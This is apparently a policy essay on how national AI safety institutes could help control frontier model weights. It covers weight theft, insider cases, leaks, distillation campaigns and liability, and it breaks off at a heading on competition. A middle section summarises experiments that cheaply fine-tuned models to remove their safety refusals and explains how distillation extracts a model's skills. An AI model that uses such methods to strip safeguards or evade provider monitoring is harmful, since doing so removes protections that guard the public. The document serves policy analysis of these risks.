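# National AI safety institutes and the spread of frontier model weights

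## Model weights, diversion and the national institutes

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence and researches its risks. Britain set up the first one in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI). It belongs to an international network with nine other members, including the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These bodies exist mainly to find out what new models can do. Who has a copy of a model is a separate issue, and for the most capable models it may be more serious. Anyone who has the files containing a model's weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards without the developer's permission.

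### What weights are

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A working model consists of an architecture, which specifies the operations and their order, and weights, which are the numbers the model multiplies by. The weights start as random values. The developer then runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The resulting weights contain whatever the model has learned about subjects such as chemistry or programming. The architecture takes up a few pages of code, and skilled engineers can often work it out, but the only ways to get the weights are to do the training or copy the result.

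Training is expensive because it takes so much arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token of training text, so a model with N weights and D tokens of text needs about 6ND operations. A hypothetical but realistic model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single AI chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would take about 475 years to do this, and a cluster of 10,000 such chips about two and a half weeks. Failed runs, data and salaries add to the cost. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Such models, at or near the highest level of general ability at a given time, are called frontier models.

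Copying the trained weights costs almost nothing. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection in under half an hour. A frontier model may be many times larger, in which case the transfer would take an afternoon or a day. Running the copy also takes little computation compared with training it. Each token of output requires about two operations per weight, so the training run in the example took as much arithmetic as generating 30 trillion tokens. Running a model of this size requires several data-centre chips, but anyone can rent those by the hour.

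### What a holder can do that a user cannot

Most people use a frontier model through an online service, where the provider runs the model on its computers and returns the answers. This lets the provider screen requests and answers, keep logs, close accounts and fix a flaw for all users at once. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who try to get round such safeguards still succeed at a high rate, but a provider that notices an attack can respond to it.

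Someone who has a model's weights can use it without going through the provider. Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to remove a model's protections: fine-tuning it for a harmful purpose (training it further on a small set of chosen examples), deleting the code that blocks harmful uses, or undoing the training that taught it to refuse. Users can also search the model for weaknesses that work on similar closed models, where the provider's monitoring would make the same search harder. Access to the weights has many legitimate uses too. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a small research group can adapt a model to a minority language that no large company serves.

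A closed-weight model is one that people can reach only through its developer's service or a partner's. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Closed models differ in how much access they allow. Some developers keep a model entirely in-house, some offer it only inside an application, and some let outside programmers send it requests from their own software. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5, which changes how the model behaves without giving them the weights. Few downloadable models are fully open source, because the developer usually keeps back the training code and data. Meta's Llama models also have restrictive licence terms.

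A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which will deter casual users, but copies on private machines remain. The term "closed" describes the developer's intentions and how well it guards the weights, not a property of the files. Someone who steals a closed model's weights has everything a download would have provided.

### Diversion and proliferation

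The term "diversion" comes from nuclear safeguards and export control. In nuclear safeguards, it means that material leaves peaceful use. Under the standard inspection agreement of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors aim to detect in good time when nuclear material goes from peaceful activities to weapons "or for purposes unknown". They usually suspect the lawful holder, a state that owns its uranium and has promised to use it only for power or research. In export control, diversion means that an item reaches an end user, a use or a country that the rules forbid. For example, a manufacturer may sell a precision machine tool in good faith to a licensed buyer that turns out to be a front, and the tool ends up in a missile factory.

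In AI, diversion can be defined as the transfer of controlled model weights from an authorised holder or use to an unauthorised one. This includes theft by a hacker, an employee leaving with a copy, and a cloud company running a model for a customer it had agreed to exclude. The nuclear sense of the term also covers unauthorised use by an authorised holder, which discussions of theft tend to miss. For example, an agency that receives a model to defend networks and uses it to attack them has diverted it, even though the weights never moved.

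The analogy with plutonium and machine tools fails in one way that affects everything an institute might do, because copying model weights leaves the original intact. Missing plutonium leaves a gap in the stock, and a machine tool diverted to a missile factory is no longer in the buyer's workshop. A developer whose weights were copied last week would still find every file in place. Nuclear inspectors can work from an inventory, but anyone guarding weights has to watch for the copying itself.

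Proliferation is a broader idea than diversion. It means growth in the number of actors who hold a dangerous capability, however they obtain it. It can happen without diversion when a developer publishes its weights, which authorises everyone to have them, or when a company trains a comparable model from scratch. A company can also train its own model on the outputs of another developer's model, a method called distillation that transfers abilities without copying weights. Diversion can also happen with little proliferation, as when a laboratory steals a model no better than its own.

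A comparison by Britain's AI Security Institute suggests how fast capabilities spread without theft. On cyber tasks, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The comparison covers only cyber tasks, and the lag may be longer in practice than on tests. Still, if it is roughly right, perfect protection of a closed model's weights would have kept that level of cyber ability out of general circulation for about half a year. That delay may be valuable, since defenders can use it to repair their systems, but security alone could not have made it longer.

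### The institutes

The British institute grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. From the start, its scope included open models and, at least in outline, the security of weights. The paper mentions insecure weights as one of the things that determined actors can exploit.

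In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better matched the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The change came with a new team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute has over 100 technical staff. It has also moved within Whitehall. The government's page for the institute now lists it under the Cabinet Office, though the institute's homepage still names the science department.

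The American body has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the department's announcement that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". On 29 September 2026 the president signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI is now officially CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most of its published assessments carry the name CAISI, which is still more familiar.

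NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre a longer and more openly national list of tasks than the British institute's. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses foreign adversaries' models, including for hidden backdoors. It also helps industry write voluntary standards and represents American interests abroad against what NIST calls burdensome regulation by other governments. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The story also says that the centre had no permanent head and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month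 earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

The European Union's AI Office differs from the national institutes in that it is part of the European Commission and helps enforce a statute, the AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. Providers do not need prior approval to put such a model on the market, so this is not a licensing system. An order to withdraw a model does little about weights that people have already downloaded.

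All three belong to a network established in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that members met in San Diego in late 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first joint guidance, completed around a meeting in Seoul in 2026. The guidance covers how outside evaluators can choose tests, make results comparable and get the best performance from a model.

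This is technical work on measurement. The network's guidance is not binding, and China is not a member. China's absence matters more for the spread of weights than for most subjects, because three of the most important developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, are Chinese.

### What AISI and CAISI may do, and five possible roles

Developers do not need permission from AISI or CAISI to train a model, sell access to it or publish its weights. The British founding paper says that the institute will not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, such as those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reported in May 2026. It also has a part in the administration's voluntary framework for testing frontier models before deployment.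 The White House settled that framework in August 2026 but had not published it weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Both institutes can ask for access, test what companies allow and report their findings to their governments.

Within those limits, or with wider powers if a legislature granted them, an institute could take up five roles in the control of weights.

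| Role | What the institute would do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | Set out how well a developer should guard its weights, and against which attackers | CAISI writes guidelines and helps industry with voluntary standards on AI security generally |
| Tester | Examine a closed model's abilities and safeguards | Both institutes do this, by agreement with developers |
| Custodian | Hold weights, or control access to them, on behalf of others and under set rules | Absent from the founding functions of AISI and from NIST's list for CAISI |
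| Adviser on access | Recommend who should receive a powerful model before the public does, or instead of it | Not a listed function of either |
| Monitor of open models | Measure what downloadable models can do and how far they trail the closed ones | Both institutes have published such work |

An institute's access to the weights depends on its role. A standard-setter does not need to see them. A tester can learn a good deal through the developer's own service, though some questions require deeper access. A custodian takes charge of the weights themselves, and if it keeps its own copy, thieves have another place to steal them from. An adviser on access handles no files, but bad advice, like a break-in, could put a model in the wrong hands.

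A national institute can monitor these models without negotiating access, because the weights are already public. NIST lists American assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all from Chinese developers and released in 2026. It is uncertain whether the centre will keep publishing such assessments. ABC News reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research.

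## How weights and capabilities escape a developer's control

The developer of a closed model intends to keep its weights private, but it can lose control of the weights or the model's capabilities in several ways. An outsider can break in. An employee can take a copy, or the knowledge needed to build something similar. Someone can expose files by mistake, and a tester or business partner can misuse access that the developer granted. A rival can also train its own model on the closed model's answers without taking the weights, which is called distillation. Developers can cut off access for some of these people afterwards, but they cannot take back a copy that has already been made.

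### Theft from outside

The worst loss is exfiltration, in which an intruder copies the weights out of the developer's systems. The thief then has the whole model at its full ability, as does anyone the thief passes it to. The developer can fix the vulnerability but cannot get the copy back. Police might seize a criminal gang's servers, but not those of a foreign intelligence agency. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded study for the London defence think tank RUSI, names state-backed groups and competitors as the main suspects. The research organisation RAND has catalogued dozens of ways to attack weights.

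Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed case of such a theft from a frontier developer as of December 2025, and none appears to have been publicly confirmed since.

That is only partly reassuring. A developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights, or may notice and keep quiet. Hurel and colleagues note that disclosure of incidents involving frontier models is still limited and that no comprehensive system exists for reporting them publicly. But a thief who sold or published a stolen model would probably be found out, because the developer would recognise how its own model behaves. The lack of known thefts is therefore decent evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model to sell it, but poor evidence about spies, who would run the model privately.

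Outsiders can also recover a small part of a model's weights without breaking in. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this to a commercial language model by querying it. Nobody has publicly shown how to recover a whole frontier model this way.

### Insiders

Employees are already inside the defences that keep outsiders away. The best-documented case of insider theft in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During the same period, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one young Chinese company and was founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the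 files to his own computer.

Prosecutors accused Ding of taking documents about Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not accuse him of taking a model. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Hurel and colleagues call this kind of loss "capability reconstruction", in which the thief learns enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model. The recipient still needs chips, data, money and time, so know-how is much less useful than weights to someone who wants a dangerous model next month. It may be more useful than weights to a company that plans to build models for the next ten years.

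In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the theft convictions, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

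Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The engineer still took two thousand pages from one of the best-defended companies in the world. Weights might have been harder to take, because a large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, whereas two thousand pages of text and diagrams probably fit into less than one. An alarm on large outgoing transfers could catch an employee who copied weights but miss one who copied notes. The prosecution also shows how slowly the law works, since it began almost two years after the first uploads. Even a conviction cannot take know-how back from the people who received it.

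### Leaks and misused access

The one famous leak of a developer's weights began in February 2023, when Meta distributed LLaMA, a language model it had not made public, to approved outside researchers. Someone then posted the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Anyone could then download it, and Meta could not recall the copies. That July, Meta itself made the next version, Llama 2, openly available.

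Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. That classification is incomplete, because although Meta did not intend to publish the model, whoever put it on BitTorrent presumably did. If an approved researcher was responsible, the leak was a clear case of diversion. Either way, each outside party that receives its own copy of the weights adds another place from which they can leak, and the developer's internal security does not protect that copy.

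Sharing a model through a service carries the smaller risk that people will use it without permission. In April 2026, a small group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. They got in partly because one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said that the breach stayed within the contractor's environment and did not affect its own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. Neither report indicates that the group copied the weights.

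The group gained access to a powerful model, and an hour with a capable hacking tool can do lasting damage. But Anthropic still ran the model and could cut off the group's access once it identified them. Meta could not do the same to people who had copies of LLaMA's weights.

A partner can also cause a loss without meaning to. Hurel and colleagues warn about stolen login credentials and about access that stays open after the work is finished. As an example of credential theft, they cite an attack that Google's threat analysts reported in August 2025. Attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a business chatbot made by Salesloft, and used them to take large volumes of data from many of Drift's customers. An institute that tests models from several developers is in a similar position to Salesloft, because whoever steals its credentials may get into more than one company's systems.

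### Distillation

Distillation requires no break-in. The distiller (the company training its own model) writes a large number of prompts, sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the same answers. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

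loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student assigns to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the student comes to find the teacher's answers likely. This is the same arithmetic as ordinary training on text, except that another model wrote the text.

The teacher can help in other ways too. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes rivals who used Claude models to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for good attempts. Some also had Claude grade their own models' work. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is often the most valuable material, because the student can learn from it how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Providers have good reason to hide that reasoning, but hiding it is difficult. *Stolen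 AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported that the security firm Xint had found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which might have made distillation cheaper.

Developers routinely and legitimately use distillation, typically to make a smaller and cheaper version of their own model. The dispute is about companies that distil someone else's model in violation of its terms of service.

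Distillation gives the student model skills in the areas that the prompts covered. The student does not receive the teacher's weights or architecture, and skills in other areas transfer poorly. The result is a different model that resembles the teacher in some respects, so it is misleading to treat distillation as model theft, as Hurel and colleagues do when they class it as a way to acquire "a functional copy". Headlines about stolen models also conflate the two.

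Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities spread without them. The loss of safeguards is plausible, since a company that wants useful answers has little reason to collect refusals. But the original model's safeguards also apply to the distiller's requests. If they work, the original model refuses to help with a biological weapon, and the distilled model is not trained on such an answer. The distilled model still gains general skill, above all in programming, where the same ability can be used to repair software or to attack it. Distillation is therefore probably a greater worry for cyber-attacks than for biological weapons.

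#### The companies' figures

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic, which gave the fullest account, counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

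If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the sixteen million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about a third of one per cent of the 10 trillion on which a large model might train. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they would cost about $480,000. This much data can help a lot in the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to work through problems and use tools, and where good examples are scarce. It cannot replace the long first stage, in which a model learns language and most of its knowledge. By the same estimate, DeepSeek obtained only 300 million tokens from Claude, so Claude alone is unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's success.

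#### The September 2026 advisory

The American government has gone further than the companies. Its main account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these six companies' development strategy and say that it makes development faster and cheaper.

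The agencies allege that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. They advise American companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation. Altering answers could harm honest customers whom a company suspects by mistake.

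The dates in the section on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list about a dozen models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 came out in January 2025 and the first V3 a month before it. Data from the later American models may have gone into updates of V3, but it cannot have gone into the original models that made DeepSeek famous. The error does not show that the accusation is false, but it suggests that readers should not rely too much on the details.

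OpenAI had made an earlier version of the charge in early 2025, when it said DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers responded in exchanges with referees that *Nature* published alongside the R1 paper in September 2025. They said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that they had trained its base model on web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text.

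#### How much distillation explains

Neither Anthropic nor the three agencies have published the evidence needed to determine how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. Anthropic says that it traced the accounts through network addresses, the technical details of requests and, in some cases, help from other companies. This could establish who sent the requests. Measuring how much the answers helped would require training the same model with and without them, which only the Chinese developers can do. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and cites the finding to defend American export controls on chips, arguing that the apparent success of Chinese developers depends in significant part on American models.

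The government's statements seem to conflict on how well distillation spreads capabilities. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum on Chinese distillation. He said that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), and argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If so, distillation spreads dangerous capabilities less effectively than the September advisory implies. The two positions are compatible if distilled models do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, but then test scores would overstate how far the capabilities have spread. ASIS International, an association of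 security professionals, quotes a commentator who said that such beliefs now shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

It seems most reasonable to conclude that the campaigns happened and helped, and that nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Even a modest effect matters because several of the accused companies publish their weights. A skill can pass from a closed American model to a Chinese model trained on its answers, and then to anyone with an internet connection. The American provider can close the accounts at any stage, but it cannot take back the answers or undo the training.

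### How easily safeguards come off

Theft and leaks of weights are more alarming because whoever holds the weights can run the model without the filters on the provider's service and train it to stop refusing requests.

Removing a model's safety training has been cheap for years. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a 2023 experiment in which Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, for under $200 worth of computing. In another early experiment, further training on about a hundred examples was enough to do the same to other models. A third group found that even harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals.

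The cost is low partly because Lermen's group used low-rank adaptation, a general technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A square matrix with 8,192 rows contains about 67 million numbers. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, and if each is 16 numbers wide, the two together contain only 262,144, or 0.4 per cent as many. Refusal is also less deeply trained than the model's knowledge. The model learned chemistry and programming from trillions of tokens and refusals from far fewer, so a little training can undo the refusals without much damage to the knowledge.

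Newer models have the same weakness. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a version by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The experiment showed that safety training could still be removed from a recent model, even though the developer had every reason to make that training robust. It did not establish the lowest current cost of removing it, because OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers.

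Customers can sometimes remove a closed model's protections without holding its weights. Toh and Jain point to an experiment in which researchers did this through the developer's own fine-tuning service. However, the provider of such a service can notice what the customer is doing and withdraw the altered model.

Toh and Jain conclude that testing a model before release reveals little about the versions that others later make from it. This is right about safeguards but too strong about abilities. A tester who finds that a model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests has learned almost nothing about a stolen copy. But if the model can plan a cyber-attack with its safeguards switched off, the tester knows that a thief could use it to do at least that. Testers concerned about theft should therefore examine the model without its safeguards.

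### What an institute could affect

No national AI safety institute can arrest an employee or close a fraudulent account. The American institute did not co-author the September advisory, although measuring Chinese models is one of its tasks. An institute has the most influence where outsiders receive access, partly because it is one of those outsiders.

| Route | What leaves | Who gains | Can the developer undo it? | What an institute could affect |
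|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside theft | The full weights | The thief, and anyone the thief supplies | No | The standard of security, if developers adopt its advice or a law requires them to |
| Insiders | Weights or know-how | A new employer, a rival or a foreign state | No, though courts can punish the thief | Standards for staff access and monitoring; investigation belongs to the police |
| Accidental leaks | Anything from documents to full weights | Potentially everyone | Only if nobody has copied the files | Standards, and the care it takes with any files it holds |
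| Misuse of a tester's or partner's access | Use of the model, or a copy if the developer supplied the weights | The tester or partner, or someone using its credentials | Yes for access through a service; no for a copy | A great deal: its own conduct as a tester, and advice on who should receive access |
| Distillation | Skills, through the model's answers | The company that trains the student, and the public if it releases the weights | The developer can stop further queries but cannot recover the answers | Measurement of how close the students come, and the exchange of warnings between companies; it cannot block the queries |

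## Why the risk is an argument for independent public oversight

Developers know that their weights are valuable and have their own reasons to guard them. A case for public oversight therefore has to show that those reasons are too weak, or that developers lack something only a public body can supply. There are four main arguments. A developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. Outsiders cannot check what it says about its security. Governments know things about attackers that companies do not. Competition penalises a developer that slows down to secure its models. The arguments vary in strength, and they do not all support the same kind of oversight.

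### The developer bears only part of the harm

Developers will spend less on security than would be best for everyone if three things are true: theft of a frontier model would harm people other than its developer, the developer would not have to compensate most of them, and companies base their security budgets on their own losses. Economists call a cost like this, which falls on people outside a transaction, a negative externality. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made the general version of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, where they expected companies to under-invest in preventing harms to third parties.

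An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that spending an extra $200 million a year on security would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%.

| Whose losses count | Expected yearly loss at 10% | Expected yearly loss at 5% | Saving | Cost of the security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's only | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | $200 million |
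| Everyone's | $2.1 billion | $1.05 billion | $1.05 billion | $200 million |

The developer won't spend $200 million to save itself $50 million. Even a perfect defence would save it only $100 million a year. But when everyone's savings are counted, the same $200 million saves more than five times its cost.

Companies already guard their weights because they are worth so much, and the example allows for this. Suppose the developer had earlier spent $20 million a year to cut the chance of theft from 30% to 10%. That saved it an expected $200 million a year, so it had good reason to spend the money, but the problem is that it doesn't reduce the risk any further.

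Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, uses a formula that captures these diminishing returns. Choi's model concerns firms that deploy AI in their own operations, but the formula gives a rough idea of the gap for weights too. The chance of a breach is a / (a + d), where d is spending on security and a measures how much there is to attack. If a breach would cost a fixed sum L, the firm wants to minimise

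L × a / (a + d) + d.

The developer spends until a + d = √(aL), which leaves a chance of theft of √(a/L). If it counts a loss of $1 billion instead of $21 billion, it therefore stops spending when the chance of theft is √21, or about 4.6, times the level that would be best for everyone.

How much this matters depends on the real numbers, which nobody knows. In the first example, a developer that stood to lose more than $4 billion would buy the extra security unprompted, and a company worth hundreds of billions might well lose that much if a thief sold its model. But it might lose very little if a foreign intelligence service stole the model and ran it in secret, and that could be the most harmful theft for everyone else. The $20 billion should also exclude harm that would have happened anyway. If open models will have the same abilities in six months, the theft mostly makes the harm happen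 sooner.

The security also has to work. Even counting everyone's losses, the $200 million would be worth spending only if it cut the chance of theft by at least about one percentage point. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes protecting weights against the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. The externality argument is therefore a reason to require effective security rather than a large budget.

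### Liability and insurance

The law could make developers pay for losses to other people that they might otherwise ignore. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal et al., 2023) proposed making developers liable for damage above a set threshold if they release a frontier model's weights or fail to keep them secure.

Liability would not have to work perfectly. In the example, the developer buys the extra security once it expects to pay at least 15% of other people's losses, because 5% of ($1 billion + 15% of $20 billion) is $200 million, the price of that security. A legal system that caught one careless developer in six and made it pay in full would be enough.

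Liability may not give developers enough reason to protect their weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that causation and attribution are hard to prove, especially when a malicious actor comes between the developer and the harm. The victim of a cyber-attack would have to show that the attacker used a stolen model, identify the model, and prove that its developer had been careless. If a spy agency took the weights, the victim may never learn of the theft. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that the damage might also exceed what a developer could pay. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so liability gives it no reason to guard against damage beyond that amount.

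Compulsory insurance would deal with part of this, since the insurer pays when the developer cannot. It would also make developers pay more for bad security. Covering the other parties' $20 billion would cost at least $2 billion a year at a 10% chance of theft and $1 billion at 5%, so a developer would have good reason to spend $200 million on security to get the lower premium.

But the insurer would have to distinguish a developer with a 5% risk from one with a 10% risk. It has no confirmed theft from a frontier developer to base its estimates on, and some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It would also need someone to inspect the company on site. Insurance could supply the incentive and much of the money for outside checks, but it could not replace them.

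### What outsiders cannot check

A developer has an interest in making its security look good. It also has a legitimate reason not to publish the details, because they would help attackers. As a result, outsiders cannot test its claims. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. The commitments are welcome, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping them.

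The visible parts of a company's security can mislead outsiders. Brundage and colleagues describe a developer that protects its public service well, with careful logins and monitoring, but leaves its weight storage or internal code exposed. Someone who tested only the service would be falsely reassured.

Brundage and colleagues hope that audits will let careful developers win customers from careless ones. This may work for risks that customers bear themselves, such as leaks of their data. The argument is less convincing for the theft of weights, because a model works just as well for its customers after someone has stolen a copy.

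Someone should therefore inspect the company, but it need not be a civil servant. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing, because governments have trouble hiring enough experts and keeping up with new models. They propose four levels of audit. The lowest takes a few weeks, relies heavily on what the company says and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next takes months, costs perhaps $1 million or more, and can catch negligence and basic security failures. The top two would look for concealment and deliberate deception and cost several million dollars a year, but they were not yet feasible in January 2026. These are rough estimates, but even the highest is much less than the $200 million in the example.

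Private auditing has a bad record when the auditor depends on the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as examples of what can happen when an auditor gets most of its revenue from a few large clients. Financial auditors typically follow a rule of thumb that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that specialist auditors would struggle to stay under such a limit.

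As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisor for the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron. This body could discipline bad auditors and withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Several of them work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, so they have a stake in the private option. Their argument is still a good one, and it shows that government employees need not carry out every inspection. But the private system they describe depends on public oversight, so the case for that oversight stands.

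### What governments know about attackers

A developer planning its defences has to guess who will attack and how. Intelligence services sometimes know, because they spy on the attackers. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers lack the classified intelligence that governments have, and may be unable to build adequate protection alone. The argument assumes that developers would act differently if they knew more, which is plausible. A company that learned a foreign service was bribing data-centre technicians would spend its money differently from one expecting fraudulent emails.

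On its face, though, this is an argument for sharing information with companies, which governments can do without overseeing them, as the American agencies did in their September advisory on distillation. Oversight adds something only where the government cannot share what it knows. An inspector with a security clearance could test a developer's defences against a secret method of attack and say what needs fixing without revealing the source. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, but they think the highest level of audit would probably need government involvement, partly for access to national security information.

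Governments have also failed to protect their own secrets. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people. Starting in 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that security researchers traced to the NSA. Like leaked weights, the published tools could not be recalled. In May 2017 other attackers built one of them, EternalBlue, into WannaCry, a self-spreading program that disrupted hospitals in Britain.

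These breaches are good evidence against assuming that a government would guard weights better than a developer does. They matter less for inspection, because an inspector does not need to keep the weights. But a government file listing every leading developer's unrepaired weaknesses would still be worth stealing, so inspectors should keep as few such records as they can.

### Competition

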